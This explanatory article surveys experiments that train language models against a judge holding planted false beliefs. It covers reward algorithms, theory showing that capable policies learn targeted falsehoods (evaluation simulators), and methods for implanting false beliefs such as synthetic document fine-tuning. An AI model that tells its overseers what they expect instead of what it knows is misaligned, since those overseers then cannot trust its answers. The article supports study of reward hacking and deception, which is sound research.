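# Fine-tuning language models against a judge that holds false beliefs

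## What the experiment is and the terms it uses

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then fine-tune it. In many forms of fine-tuning, the model answers questions, a scorer rates the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a second language model. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which they deliberately make the scorer wrong about a chosen subject, train a model on its scores, and examine which falsehoods the model picks up.

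Suppose the scorer believes that apples are square. The model in training gets a short passage that describes apples as round, and then a question about their shape. It gets a low score for answering "round" and a high score for answering "square". No instruction tells the model to say false things, and the stated goal of training is to give answers that the scorer believes are true. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues ran the original experiment in 2023, with a scorer that had false beliefs about fruit. One of their trained models, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, answered that apples are square even though the text it was given said "Apples are round". When a user asked whether it was sure, it replied that apples are definitely square.

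### Policy, judge and reward

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses an action in a given situation. Here the situation is a question and the action is an answer. The *judge* is the model or person whose verdict on an answer serves as the training signal. The *reward* is the verdict expressed as a number. It can be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, or it can be the judge's estimated probability that the answer is true, which Hofstätter and colleagues used in their reinforcement learning runs.

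A few lines of code can check the answer to a maths problem if that answer is a number such as 42. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a language model is usually brought in when no rule can check the answer, and it acts as a verifier by comparing the answer with a reference. In the paper's own runs, the judge's verdict is the only reward, so the policy has no other source of correction during this stage of training and any error in the judge's beliefs carries over into the reward.

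A *planted false belief* is a mistake about chosen facts that the experimenter puts into the judge. "Belief" is shorthand for a steady pattern of verdicts, and the experiment doesn't depend on the judge having an inner life. The experimenter usually also builds a *clean judge* in the same way but with correct labels, uses it to measure how true the policy's answers are, and can use it to train a second policy for comparison. The *error share*, which the 2023 study called the degree of poisoning, is the proportion of training questions on which the judge is wrong.

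### How verdicts change the policy

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The experimenter takes a set of questions with candidate answers, throws out every answer the judge refuses, and trains the policy to reproduce the rest word by word. With the apple judge, the experimenter keeps "square" and throws out "round".

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the refused answers too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one not. For each answer they compute how far the logarithm of its probability has moved from its value in a frozen copy of the starting model. Call that shift Δ. The loss for a pair is

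loss = −log σ(β × (Δ of the preferred answer − Δ of the other)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely the policy stays to the starting model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Their method was meant for human preferences, but a judge's verdicts serve just as well: pair an accepted answer with a refused one.

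In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training, so the judge scores the current policy's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a loop in which the policy answers, the scorer rates the answer, and an optimiser slightly changes the policy's weights. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the *advantage* of an answer, which is how much better it scored than the policy's average.

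Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets this estimate from an additional network, the value model, which learns to predict future reward. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward beats the prediction and less likely if it falls short. PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides the new probability of what the policy wrote by the old one, and once this ratio leaves a set range in the favoured direction (say above 1.2 for a good answer), PPO stops encouraging further change in that direction.

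*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works without the value model. The policy writes several answers to one question, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight answers about the shape of apples. Seven are "round" and one, by chance, is "square". The apple judge accepts only "square", so the average reward is 0.125. "Square" gets an advantage of about +2.5, and each "round" gets about −0.35. A single sampling error can therefore shift the policy quite strongly. If all eight answers had been "round", they would have received the same reward, and the group would not have pushed the policy in either direction.

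### Two kinds of mistake and two measures of truth

A judge makes a *false acceptance* when it rewards a wrong answer, as when the apple judge approves "square", and a *false rejection* when it fails to reward a right one, such as "round". Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. A planted belief like the one about apples produces both kinds of error. Flaws that nobody planted can be stranger and can produce more of one error than the other. For example, Lyu and colleagues found a judge that accepted a lone opening curly bracket as the correct answer to 63% of their maths problems.

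With a mistaken judge there are also two ways to grade the policy. Its *truthfulness* is the share of its answers that are true. Its *evaluated truthfulness* is the share that the mistaken judge takes to be true. Take a test of 100 questions, half of them about fruit, and a judge that is wrong about every fruit question and right about everything else. Assume also that the judge accepts any false answer about fruit. (This is a simplification, since a policy could call apples triangular and please nobody.)

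| How the policy answers | Truthfulness | Evaluated truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Truly on every question | 100% | 50% |
| Falsely on fruit, truly elsewhere | 50% | 100% |
| Falsely on every question | 0% | 50% |

The false answers in the middle row are *targeted falsehoods*, meaning that the policy gives them where the judge is mistaken and answers truly elsewhere. A policy that had merely become worse at answering questions would look more like the bottom row. An experimenter therefore needs both measures, taken separately for fruit and for other subjects.

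Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the equation that connects the two columns. If *a* is the policy's truthfulness, then

evaluated truthfulness = a × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − a) × false-positive rate.

In the middle row, *a* is 0.5, the judge rejects none of the right answers and accepts all of the wrong ones, and the sum is 1. In the bottom row, the same judge accepts only half of the wrong answers. The false-positive rate therefore depends on which wrong answers the policy gives, and training can raise it without changing the judge. Zhou measured this with a frozen judge that scored a policy's answers to grade-school maths problems. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 after one round of DPO on the model's own verdicts.

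Zhou gave the judge no reference answers and planted no mistake, but kept a hidden answer key to check where the judge's verdicts were wrong. On the full test set, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low with an answer format that suppressed the policy's reasoning. This left many wrong answers that training could make more acceptable to the judge.

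### Why plant the mistake

Zhou could use an answer key because school maths questions have known answers. When people judge the answers, developers rarely know which questions their raters get wrong, and if they did, they would presumably correct the raters. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state formally that feedback cannot depend directly on facts the developers do not observe. On such facts, an evaluator can do no better than reward answers that match its own best guess.

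Some evidence suggests that this matters with real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback, or on an automatic stand-in for it, can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. The evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on one reading-comprehension set-up and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming, with hardly any gain in the model's correctness.

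Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question the evidence for this finding in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model scored answers about a story without having access to the story. The policy received so little of the story that about 86 to 88% of the examples did not contain enough to determine the correct answer. When they reran one setting with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Much of the dispute is about what information the judge had, and whether the gaps in it were a realistic feature of the experiment or a bug.

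A planted mistake settles that beforehand. The experimenter knows where the judge is wrong, can raise or lower the share of errors, and can repeat the experiment with a judge that has no planted errors. Hofstätter and colleagues chose fruit as the subject because a model's earlier training should have given it mostly true information about fruit, and because their existing question set contained almost nothing about it. If the policy then starts producing false statements about fruit, the judge is the most likely cause.

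The method gives up realism. Wen and colleagues are wary of experiments that induce bad behaviour on purpose. They tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on the model from their own training runs. Putting a mistake in the judge is arguably a milder intervention than training a bad habit directly into the policy, at least under reinforcement learning, where the policy has to find the rewarded falsehood by itself. Still, real raters' errors are unlikely to be confined to a single topic such as fruit.

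### Error, lie and deception

An experimenter can know that "square" is false and that the judge rewarded it without knowing what kind of falsehood it is. This section distinguishes three words, each with an example answer about an apple.

- An *error* is a false statement that agrees with the speaker's own belief. The policy says that apples are square and, when someone asks for an object that will roll down a ramp, passes over the apple for the same reason.
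- A *lie* is a false statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief. The policy says that apples are square and then picks the apple for the ramp.
- *Deception* is intentionally causing another to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. The policy takes apples to be round and tells a child that they are square so that the child will think so.

Friedl and colleagues make a related distinction between truthfulness, saying what is true, and honesty, saying what one believes. A policy that states its own mistaken belief is honest but not truthful, and a policy that lies is neither.

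*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that an agent can deceive without lying, through true statements or strategic omission. For example, a policy asked about apples might reply that growers in Japan sell cube-shaped fruit. This is true of watermelons, but the child may wrongly conclude that it is true of apples. The same paper separates deception from persuasion by how the agent treats the claim it promotes. A policy that argues that apples are square, and consistently acts as though they were, is persuading.

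The apple judge is a slightly awkward example of a deceived party. It already believed apples were square before the policy answered, so the policy can hardly have caused that belief, though it may cause another false one, such as that its answers are reliable. A person who later asks the trained policy about apples is a more straightforward example. In both cases, showing deception requires evidence about what the policy believes and what its answer is for, and the judge's scores alone are not enough to establish either.

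That leaves three questions for the experiments:

- When does the policy take up the judge's errors? Its earlier training and the passage in front of it both point to "round", and only the reward points the other way.
- How does this change with size? A larger policy has more true information to draw on, but it may also be quicker to pick up where the judge departs from the truth. The judge's size could matter as well.
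- When does the result count as deception, as opposed to an error that training has instilled or a lie without the further intention?

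## Why a mistaken judge rewards the answer it expects

In the apple experiment, only the reward favours "square". According to an earlier theoretical argument, the reward is enough to produce that answer, because a policy that maximises reward will give the judge's answer whenever it can tell what that answer is. The argument comes from work on the broader problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows when nobody can check the report.

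### Reporting the facts or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the system has to account for the tampering, so in some sense it has the information people need. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

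The training answers come from people who watch the video, and two different kinds of reporter could learn to match them. A *direct translator* translates the system's own picture of the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video. As long as people get the training questions right, both reporters give the same answers and score equally well. But when a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

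If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, the direct translator loses marks for giving the true answer, while the human simulator copies the mistake and keeps a perfect score. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training favours the human simulator if people make any mistakes at all. With the apple judge in place of the people, the human simulator becomes a policy that answers "square".

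In an essay from the same year, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano similarly argued that if the training data contain predictable errors, a policy that games the scoring can do better than one that answers honestly. Predictability matters because with some errors, a policy gains nothing by lying. Friedl and colleagues work out which errors make lying advantageous.

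### Drawing the judge into the diagram

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which arrows show what depends on what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for the quantity that training maximises. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the decision-maker sees that fact when choosing.

For the apple question, the diagram would contain these parts:

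- *Y* is the true shape of apples, and it influences what the passage says.
- *D* is the policy's answer. Arrows run into it from the passage and the question.
- *E* is the answer that the judge takes to be correct, which also depends on the passage and the question.
- *U* is the reward. It is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

There is no arrow from *Y* to *U*, so the true shape of apples can affect the reward only by way of the judge. With a clean judge this route works well: apples are round, the passage describes them as round, and the judge rewards "round". A planted false belief breaks the link between the passage and *E* and leaves everything else in place. (The judges in the experiments rate an answer and don't write one of their own, so they may accept several wordings. The argument is the same if *E* stands for any answer the judge accepts.)

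A judge makes a *learnable mistake* when the policy's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. In symbols, there is a question about some variable *Y*, in some situation that occurs in training, for which

arg max P(*E* = *y* | what the policy sees) ≠ arg max P(*Y* = *y* | what the policy sees),

where "arg max" picks out the value *y* with the highest probability. Both probabilities are the true ones for that environment, so the definition concerns what the policy could work out from its inputs, whether or not it has done so yet.

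The policy can learn the apple mistake because it can detect when a question is about apples. A judge that reverses its verdict on a random quarter of all questions may be wrong just as often as one with false beliefs about fruit, but the policy cannot predict which verdicts will be reversed. On any given question, the true answer has a 75% chance of acceptance, so it is still the answer most likely to be accepted. Friedl and colleagues distinguish systematic mistakes from noisy ones in this way, and point out that noisy mistakes may leave the incentive for honesty intact.

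### The proof, step by step

If the judge makes learnable mistakes in training, every *robustly capable* policy, meaning one that stays optimal however its circumstances shift, is provably dishonest. Suppose a policy reads a passage and a question that justify 99% confidence that apples are round and 95% confidence that the judge thinks they are square. Answering "square" then has the higher expected reward, even though that answer is almost certainly false.

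1. The expected reward for an answer is the probability that the judge agrees with it. That is 0.95 for "square" and at most 0.05 for "round". The 99% appears nowhere in this calculation.
2. An optimal policy gives the answer with the highest expected reward, which is always the most probable verdict. Where the mistake is learnable, this differs from the most probable truth.
3. A robustly capable policy is optimal by definition, so it answers "square".
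4. Such a policy also has an accurate picture of the world. This step rests on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024): in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that stays close to optimal under shifting circumstances must have learned how the environment works. The policy's own best guess is therefore "round".
5. An honest policy would give that best guess as its answer. This one answers "square", so it is dishonest.

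The resulting model is called an *evaluation simulator*. It corresponds to the human simulator in the vault example, except that the judge need not be human. It still answers truthfully wherever the judge is right, so its falsehoods are targeted at the questions the judge gets wrong.

The first two steps nearly restate the reward, and they apply to weak policies as well as strong ones because "square" earns more reward than "round" whichever policy answers. The claim that the policy knows better depends on the last two steps, which require the much stronger assumption that the policy would stay optimal under every shift. A fine-tuning run on a few thousand questions comes nowhere near showing this. A less capable policy might come to believe that apples are square, in which case its answer would be an error rather than a lie. The theorem doesn't establish which of these happens in an actual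 language model.

Step 4 also depends on a few conditions in the version of the result that Friedl and colleagues cite. The policy's inputs must determine the true answer, as a passage containing "Apples are round" does. The best policy must vary with the facts of the environment. The answer must not affect the reward by changing anything in the environment, which excludes a judge that revises its opinion after reading a confident argument. The theorem is therefore about telling a judge what it already thinks. It does not fully explain cases where a policy learns to make wrong answers more convincing, as in the studies by Wen, Zhong and colleagues and by Zhou.

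The reward formula in the main text also doesn't quite fit the apple judge. The judge in the formula has a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of information, which Friedl and colleagues admit is too optimistic. The apple judge is given the passage and is still wrong. But the argument about reward depends only on the judge's answer differing predictably from the truth, so it should also apply to planted beliefs.

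### When the feedback is perfect

One might hope to avoid all this by training only on questions that the judge gets right. The main result of Friedl and colleagues, an impossibility theorem, is that this gives no guarantee either. It has three conditions:

- The reward follows the judge's best guess, and the judge makes no mistakes on the training questions.
- The judge does make mistakes in some situation outside training.
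- The training method is *indifferent* between policies that are optimal in training, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest policy.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the judge. Both goals lead to the same answers on the training questions, so a policy that pursues either one gets full reward, and its behaviour doesn't show which goal it has. Since the method could produce any policy that is optimal in training, it could produce one that aims to match the judge and therefore repeats the judge's mistakes outside training.

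This conclusion is weaker than the one about learnable mistakes. With mistakes in the training data, a robustly capable policy *must* be an evaluation simulator, and with perfect data it *may* be one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. Much depends on the condition of indifference, since real training methods favour some policies over others and might reliably find honest ones. According to Christiano's essay, a large fraction of the researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect to find some way of getting capable models to generalise honestly. The essay also argues that this may not work, because a model whose main task already requires predicting people can reuse that ability to predict their answers, whereas it may have to learn a new ability to describe its own picture of the world.

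Perfect feedback seems less worrying in practice when the judge's false belief is a planted one about fruit. Training a policy only on questions about other subjects would give it no evidence that this judge is wrong about apples, and its earlier training is unlikely to have suggested it. Widespread human misconceptions seem more of a concern, because a model can learn about them from the text it was first trained on.

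### Three policies and what they earn

When the mistakes do occur in training, we can calculate the size of the incentive. Let *s* be the share of questions the judge gets wrong, and assume as before that it accepts any false answer on those questions.

If the judge is wrong on a fraction *s* of questions, an honest policy earns an average reward of 1 − *s* per question, because it is rewarded only where the judge is right. A policy that answers falsely on every question earns *s*, and one that answers falsely only where the judge is wrong earns 1.

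| Error share *s* | Always true | False only where the judge is wrong | Always false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Targeting beats honesty by *s*, so even a rare mistake gives it some advantage. It beats constant falsehood by 1 − *s*, a lead that shrinks as the judge's errors take up more of the training set. At *s* = 1, every training question is about fruit, so targeting and constant falsehood give false answers to all of them and get the same reward. The two policies differ only on other subjects, which the training set no longer contains. In the 2023 experiment that Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues describe in *Tall tales at different scales*, falsehoods spread to other subjects at this setting.

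At the other end, where *s* = 0, the honest policy and the targeted one both earn a reward of 1, and the impossibility theorem relies on this tie.

The middle column assumes that the policy always knows when the judge is wrong. If the policy instead recognizes whether the judge is wrong with probability *q*, both on fruit and elsewhere, and answers falsely whenever it thinks the judge is mistaken, its average reward is *q*, whatever the error share *s*. This is better than honesty if *q* is greater than 1 − *s*, and better than constant falsehood if *q* is greater than *s*. At an error share of 0.25 or 0.75, it is better than both only if *q* is greater than 0.75. At an error share of 0.5, *q* only has to be greater than 0.5.

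Fruit is easy to recognise, so *q* could be close to 1 for a capable model. In that case, the theory predicts targeted falsehoods at every error share strictly between 0 and 1. A policy that cannot sort the questions at all can choose only from the outer columns. It does best by always telling the truth when *s* is below one half and always answering falsely when *s* is above it.

A standard measure of judge quality has the same turning point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic verifiers, uses a quantity *J*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. If a judge reverses its verdicts at random on a share *s* of answers, both rates equal *s*, so *J* is 1 − 2*s*. This is also the honest policy's lead over the always-false one, (1 − *s*) − *s*. One theoretical analysis in the survey predicts that the policy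 learns more slowly as *J* falls towards 0, learns nothing at 0, and gets worse below 0.

The experiments in the survey mostly fit this. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of a set of maths questions, which leaves *J* at only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard maths test, against 75.85% with correct rewards. At 50% it did not learn. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, with *J* still at 0.4.

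An error share of 40% did so little damage to Qwen presumably because nothing distinguished the affected questions from the rest. The policy could not tell which questions rewarded a wrong answer without memorising them one by one. When the judge holds a false belief about fruit, the policy can tell from the topic of the question. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude across their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often the judge errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it.

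### What the best policy leaves out

The policy described so far would earn the most reward, but training may never reach it. Lyu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can reinforce an answer only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. A model with "Apples are round" in its context may almost never write "square". Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the experimenter supplies the false answers.

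Many training methods also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, which changes the best policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case where a model learns to agree with a user's false belief, but its starting formula applies to any kind of answer. Under such a penalty, the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

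With two possible answers and a reward of 1 or 0, this multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by a fixed number, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the number is 100. If the starting model answers "square" 1% of the time, the odds rise from 1:99 to 100:99, and the new policy answers "square" about half the time. If the starting model answers "square" once in a million times, the new policy does so about once in ten thousand. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears where the starting model is already confident. An ideal policy under a penalty may therefore keep answering "round" to a judge that rewards "square".

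The formula treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all questions, so rewarding a false answer about pears can make false answers about apples more likely. Training could therefore change the model's answers more than the formula suggests, or in a different direction.

The policy may also never learn where the judge errs. If the mistakes are rare and the training method favours honesty, the policy might settle on honest answers before the mistakes have much influence. Christiano and colleagues call the amount of error that training can tolerate because of this bias a "margin of error". They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Partly for this reason, they treat mistakes in the data as a secondary problem, though they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects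 such mistakes to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful AI. An error share of 0.25 is 2,500 times 1 in 10,000, so a bias towards honesty is unlikely to offset a planted belief on this scale.

When the judge makes so many errors, the policy is more likely to learn that some false answers are rewarded than to learn exactly which ones. It might learn to answer falsely about fruit, food, or any passage written in the style of the fruit questions. The reward can correct an overly broad rule only if the training set includes questions on which that rule fails. If the training set had no questions about carrots, for example, a policy that also called carrots square would lose no reward.

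## How to give a judge a false belief and check that it holds

The theory only requires a judge whose mistakes the policy can predict. Building one takes some care, because the judge is a language model already trained on many true statements about apples, and adding a false one doesn't erase what it learned from them. An experimenter can change the judge's verdicts directly or change the beliefs those verdicts depend on.

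### Reversing the labels

Hofstätter and colleagues changed some of the labels in a judge's training data. Each training example contained a passage, a question, an answer and a label marking the answer as true or false. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to judge the answers. They trained one copy, the clean judge, on correct labels. For the other, they flipped the label on every question about fruit and left the rest unchanged.

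Flipping the labels on one subject takes little work for anyone who already has labelled answers on it, and it produces two judges that differ only in how they learned to treat that subject. However, flipped labels don't fix how widely the judge will apply the reversal. GPT-4 wrote the fruit questions, while the other questions came from an existing dataset, so the judge could in principle have learned to reverse its verdicts on anything in GPT-4's style. Testing it on fruit questions from another source, and on GPT-4 questions about something else, would show which rule it had learned.

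### Copying verdicts and editing them

It's also possible to train without a judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In some runs they copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions, removed the judge, and set the verdicts on twelve answers by hand, keeping everything else fixed. Retraining a judge is much less precise because it tends to shift other verdicts too.

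The same approach can produce a judge with no pattern in its mistakes. Yue and Vance built one that accepted a wrong answer whenever a hash of the question and answer (a number computed from the text by a fixed scrambling rule) fell in a chosen 35% of values. The judge always gives the same verdict on the same question and answer, but a policy has no practical way to predict its verdicts on a new question. It is therefore a useful control to compare with a judge that is wrong about one topic.

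Copied verdicts cover only the training questions, so the experimenter still needs a working judge to measure evaluated truthfulness on new ones. The method also works best for short answers, because a program can match "Rome" against a list but can't easily match a paragraph about apples.

### Stating the false fact in the prompt

The simplest way to give the judge a false belief is to add a false statement, such as "Apples are square", to its instructions. This takes almost no work, and deleting the statement restores the original judge.

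*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of implanting false facts. The researchers had a Claude model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and used the most effective one. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, then applied most of the facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven when the false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F. But it often abandoned the fact when a second model argued against it over four turns, or when the researchers told it to answer from common sense.

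Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) planted beliefs about a grader in the models they studied. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they give two reasons for not doing this through the prompt. A model may disbelieve an implausible claim in the prompt, and a capable model may recognise the claim as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

The first problem also applies to the apple judge, since it would read that apples are square and then, in the passage, that they are round. The second seems less serious, because a judge that plays along still gives the intended verdicts, but it could stop playing along partway through training. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

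### Fine-tuning on documents that assert the false fact

A more thorough method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, or SDF. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. For square apples, it might cover why they grow that way and how shops stack them.
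2. Extract a list of key facts from it.
3. For each key fact, have a language model think up kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbook chapters, and then write them.
4. Have the model criticise and revise each document for realism and consistency.
5. Fine-tune the target model on the results, 40,000 documents in the main runs, as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

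None of these documents needs to show a judge at work, so the belief has to carry over from the documents to the scoring. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF beliefs do carry over to quite different tasks, and that they withstood argument much better than beliefs from prompts. (They also tried AlphaEdit, which rewrites specific associations inside the model's weights, but it failed to produce coherent beliefs.)

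Each fact used 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens (word pieces), or 20 million tokens in total. Writing them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. The model typically began to believe the fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With the total held at 40,000, more varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but they greatly improved its use of the fact in related reasoning. Citing well-known experts and institutions made no difference.

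The main limit on SDF is how plausible the false claim is. After SDF on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they showed a model both the true and the false account and asked which was more likely.

This is awkward for anyone building a judge, because criticising a text and choosing between two accounts are very close to what judges do. Square apples also look like the kind of blatant falsehood that fails these tests. A subtler one should hold better, such as the claim that pears ripen from the outside in (they ripen from the inside out). Candidates are easy to screen before training, because Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the false option at that stage predicted success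 fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures.

SDF can also make a model bring up the implanted fact where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues reduced this, while still getting the model to learn the fact, by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker that they left out of the training loss.

### Training a model to believe whatever the prompt states

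SDF needs a new training run for every set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a tagged slot in its prompt.

Claude wrote about 10,000 false facts, such as "Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995", and, for each fact, documents that treated it as true. Each training example had one fact in the slot, followed by one of its documents. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to write as though the slot's contents were true. The main run used 1,025 facts and about 527,000 examples.

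Some examples had true facts in the slot, so the slot itself would not indicate a falsehood. Others were ordinary requests with an irrelevant fact or no fact, paired with the original model's answers. Without these extra examples, the false beliefs affected answers even when the prompt had no slot.

Sutradhar and Roger then tested the model on facts it had not trained on. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the belief rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The rate rose roughly logarithmically, by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase between 100 and 10,000 facts.

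A smaller test suggests that the gain did not come from longer training, even though the number of documents grew with the number of facts, at 100 documents per fact. With 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The new facts were probably easier because they came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after training on 4,000.

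The main failure was that the model sometimes treated the fact as an instruction. It would write something like "the provided facts state that..." and then answer accordingly. This was worst in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where most of the apparent belief was compliance. It acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time once Sutradhar and Roger excluded responses that cited the prompt.

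They tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 when the model acted on the fact without naming the source anywhere, including in its reasoning. The small model then matched ordinary SDF on some tests. But they acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt, since this reward is almost identical to their measure of belief.

Two other tests gave mixed results. The first reads words off the model's internal activations. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the original model processed a false fact in the slot, but had nearly disappeared in the trained models. In the second, a user objected twice to what the model had said. The original model stuck to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, the trained model in 47%, and the model trained with added reinforcement learning in 55%.

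Compliance would matter less in a judge, because a judge whose reasoning begins "the provided facts state that apples are square" will still reject "round". Dropping the false belief when challenged is more of a problem, since a policy can put arguments in its answers. Even so, the method is attractive for these experiments because the same model could hold a false belief about fruit in one run and about rivers in another. With a true fact in the slot, it could also serve as the clean judge. Sutradhar and Roger did not use their model this way.

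### Using mistakes the judge already has

The experimenter may not need to plant a false belief. Yue and Vance found that several open models, acting as judges, doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted 13 to 45% of correct answers about former states, compared with 54 to 92% of those about present-day states.

Mistakes like these are realistic and take no work to create, but the experimenter can't choose the subject and needs an answer key to find them. They can also depend on the threshold for acceptance, which makes them hard to call false beliefs. One judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic and still rejected it, because the strictest setting required more than 0.98.

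A different model may not be a reliable comparison either, because judges can make the same mistakes. On one of the question sets, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases.

### Any wrong answer, or one in particular

A judge with reversed labels and a judge that believes apples are square would both reject "round" as the shape of an apple, but they would reward different answers. The following comparison is original analysis and does not come from the cited studies.

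Suppose the passage says "Apples are round" and the question asks what shape apples are. An ideal reversed judge accepts every wrong answer, while a judge that believes apples are square accepts "square" and whatever follows from it.

| Question | Answer | Judge with reversed labels | Judge that believes apples are square |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shape are apples? | Round | Refuses | Refuses |
| What shape are apples? | Square | Accepts | Accepts |
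| What shape are apples? | Triangular | Accepts | Refuses |
| Will an apple roll down a ramp? | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| Do apples grow on trees? | Yes | Refuses | Accepts |

The policy is more likely to find the reversed judge's reward, because that judge rewards any wrong answer, while the other judge rewards only "square". Suppose the starting policy answers "round" 95% of the time, "square" 1%, and another wrong answer 4%. In a group of eight sampled answers, the chance that at least one earns a reward is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, under the reversed judge and 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, under the other. GRPO learns nothing from groups in which no answer earns a reward.

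The policy also learns different things from the two judges. Under the reversed judge, it can learn a single rule for all questions about fruit, which is to work out the true answer and say something else. The rule works on fruit that never came up in training, and the policy needs some knowledge of the truth to follow it reliably. The false answers don't have to be consistent, so the policy can call apples square in one answer and triangular in the next.

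Under the other judge, a policy that always contradicts the passage loses the reward on questions about trees and most other apple questions. To earn the reward, the policy has to learn one false claim and its consequences, which it can do without reading the passage, and it learns nothing about pears. Because the rewarded answers are consistent with each other, this policy seems more likely to end up believing what it says.

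The 2023 experiment used reversed labels, so its judge had no particular reason to prefer "square" to "triangular". The reward calculations in the previous section also assumed that the judge accepts any false answer on questions it is mistaken about. If the judge holds a more specific false belief, a policy that always answers falsely earns less reward, because many of its false answers don't match that belief.

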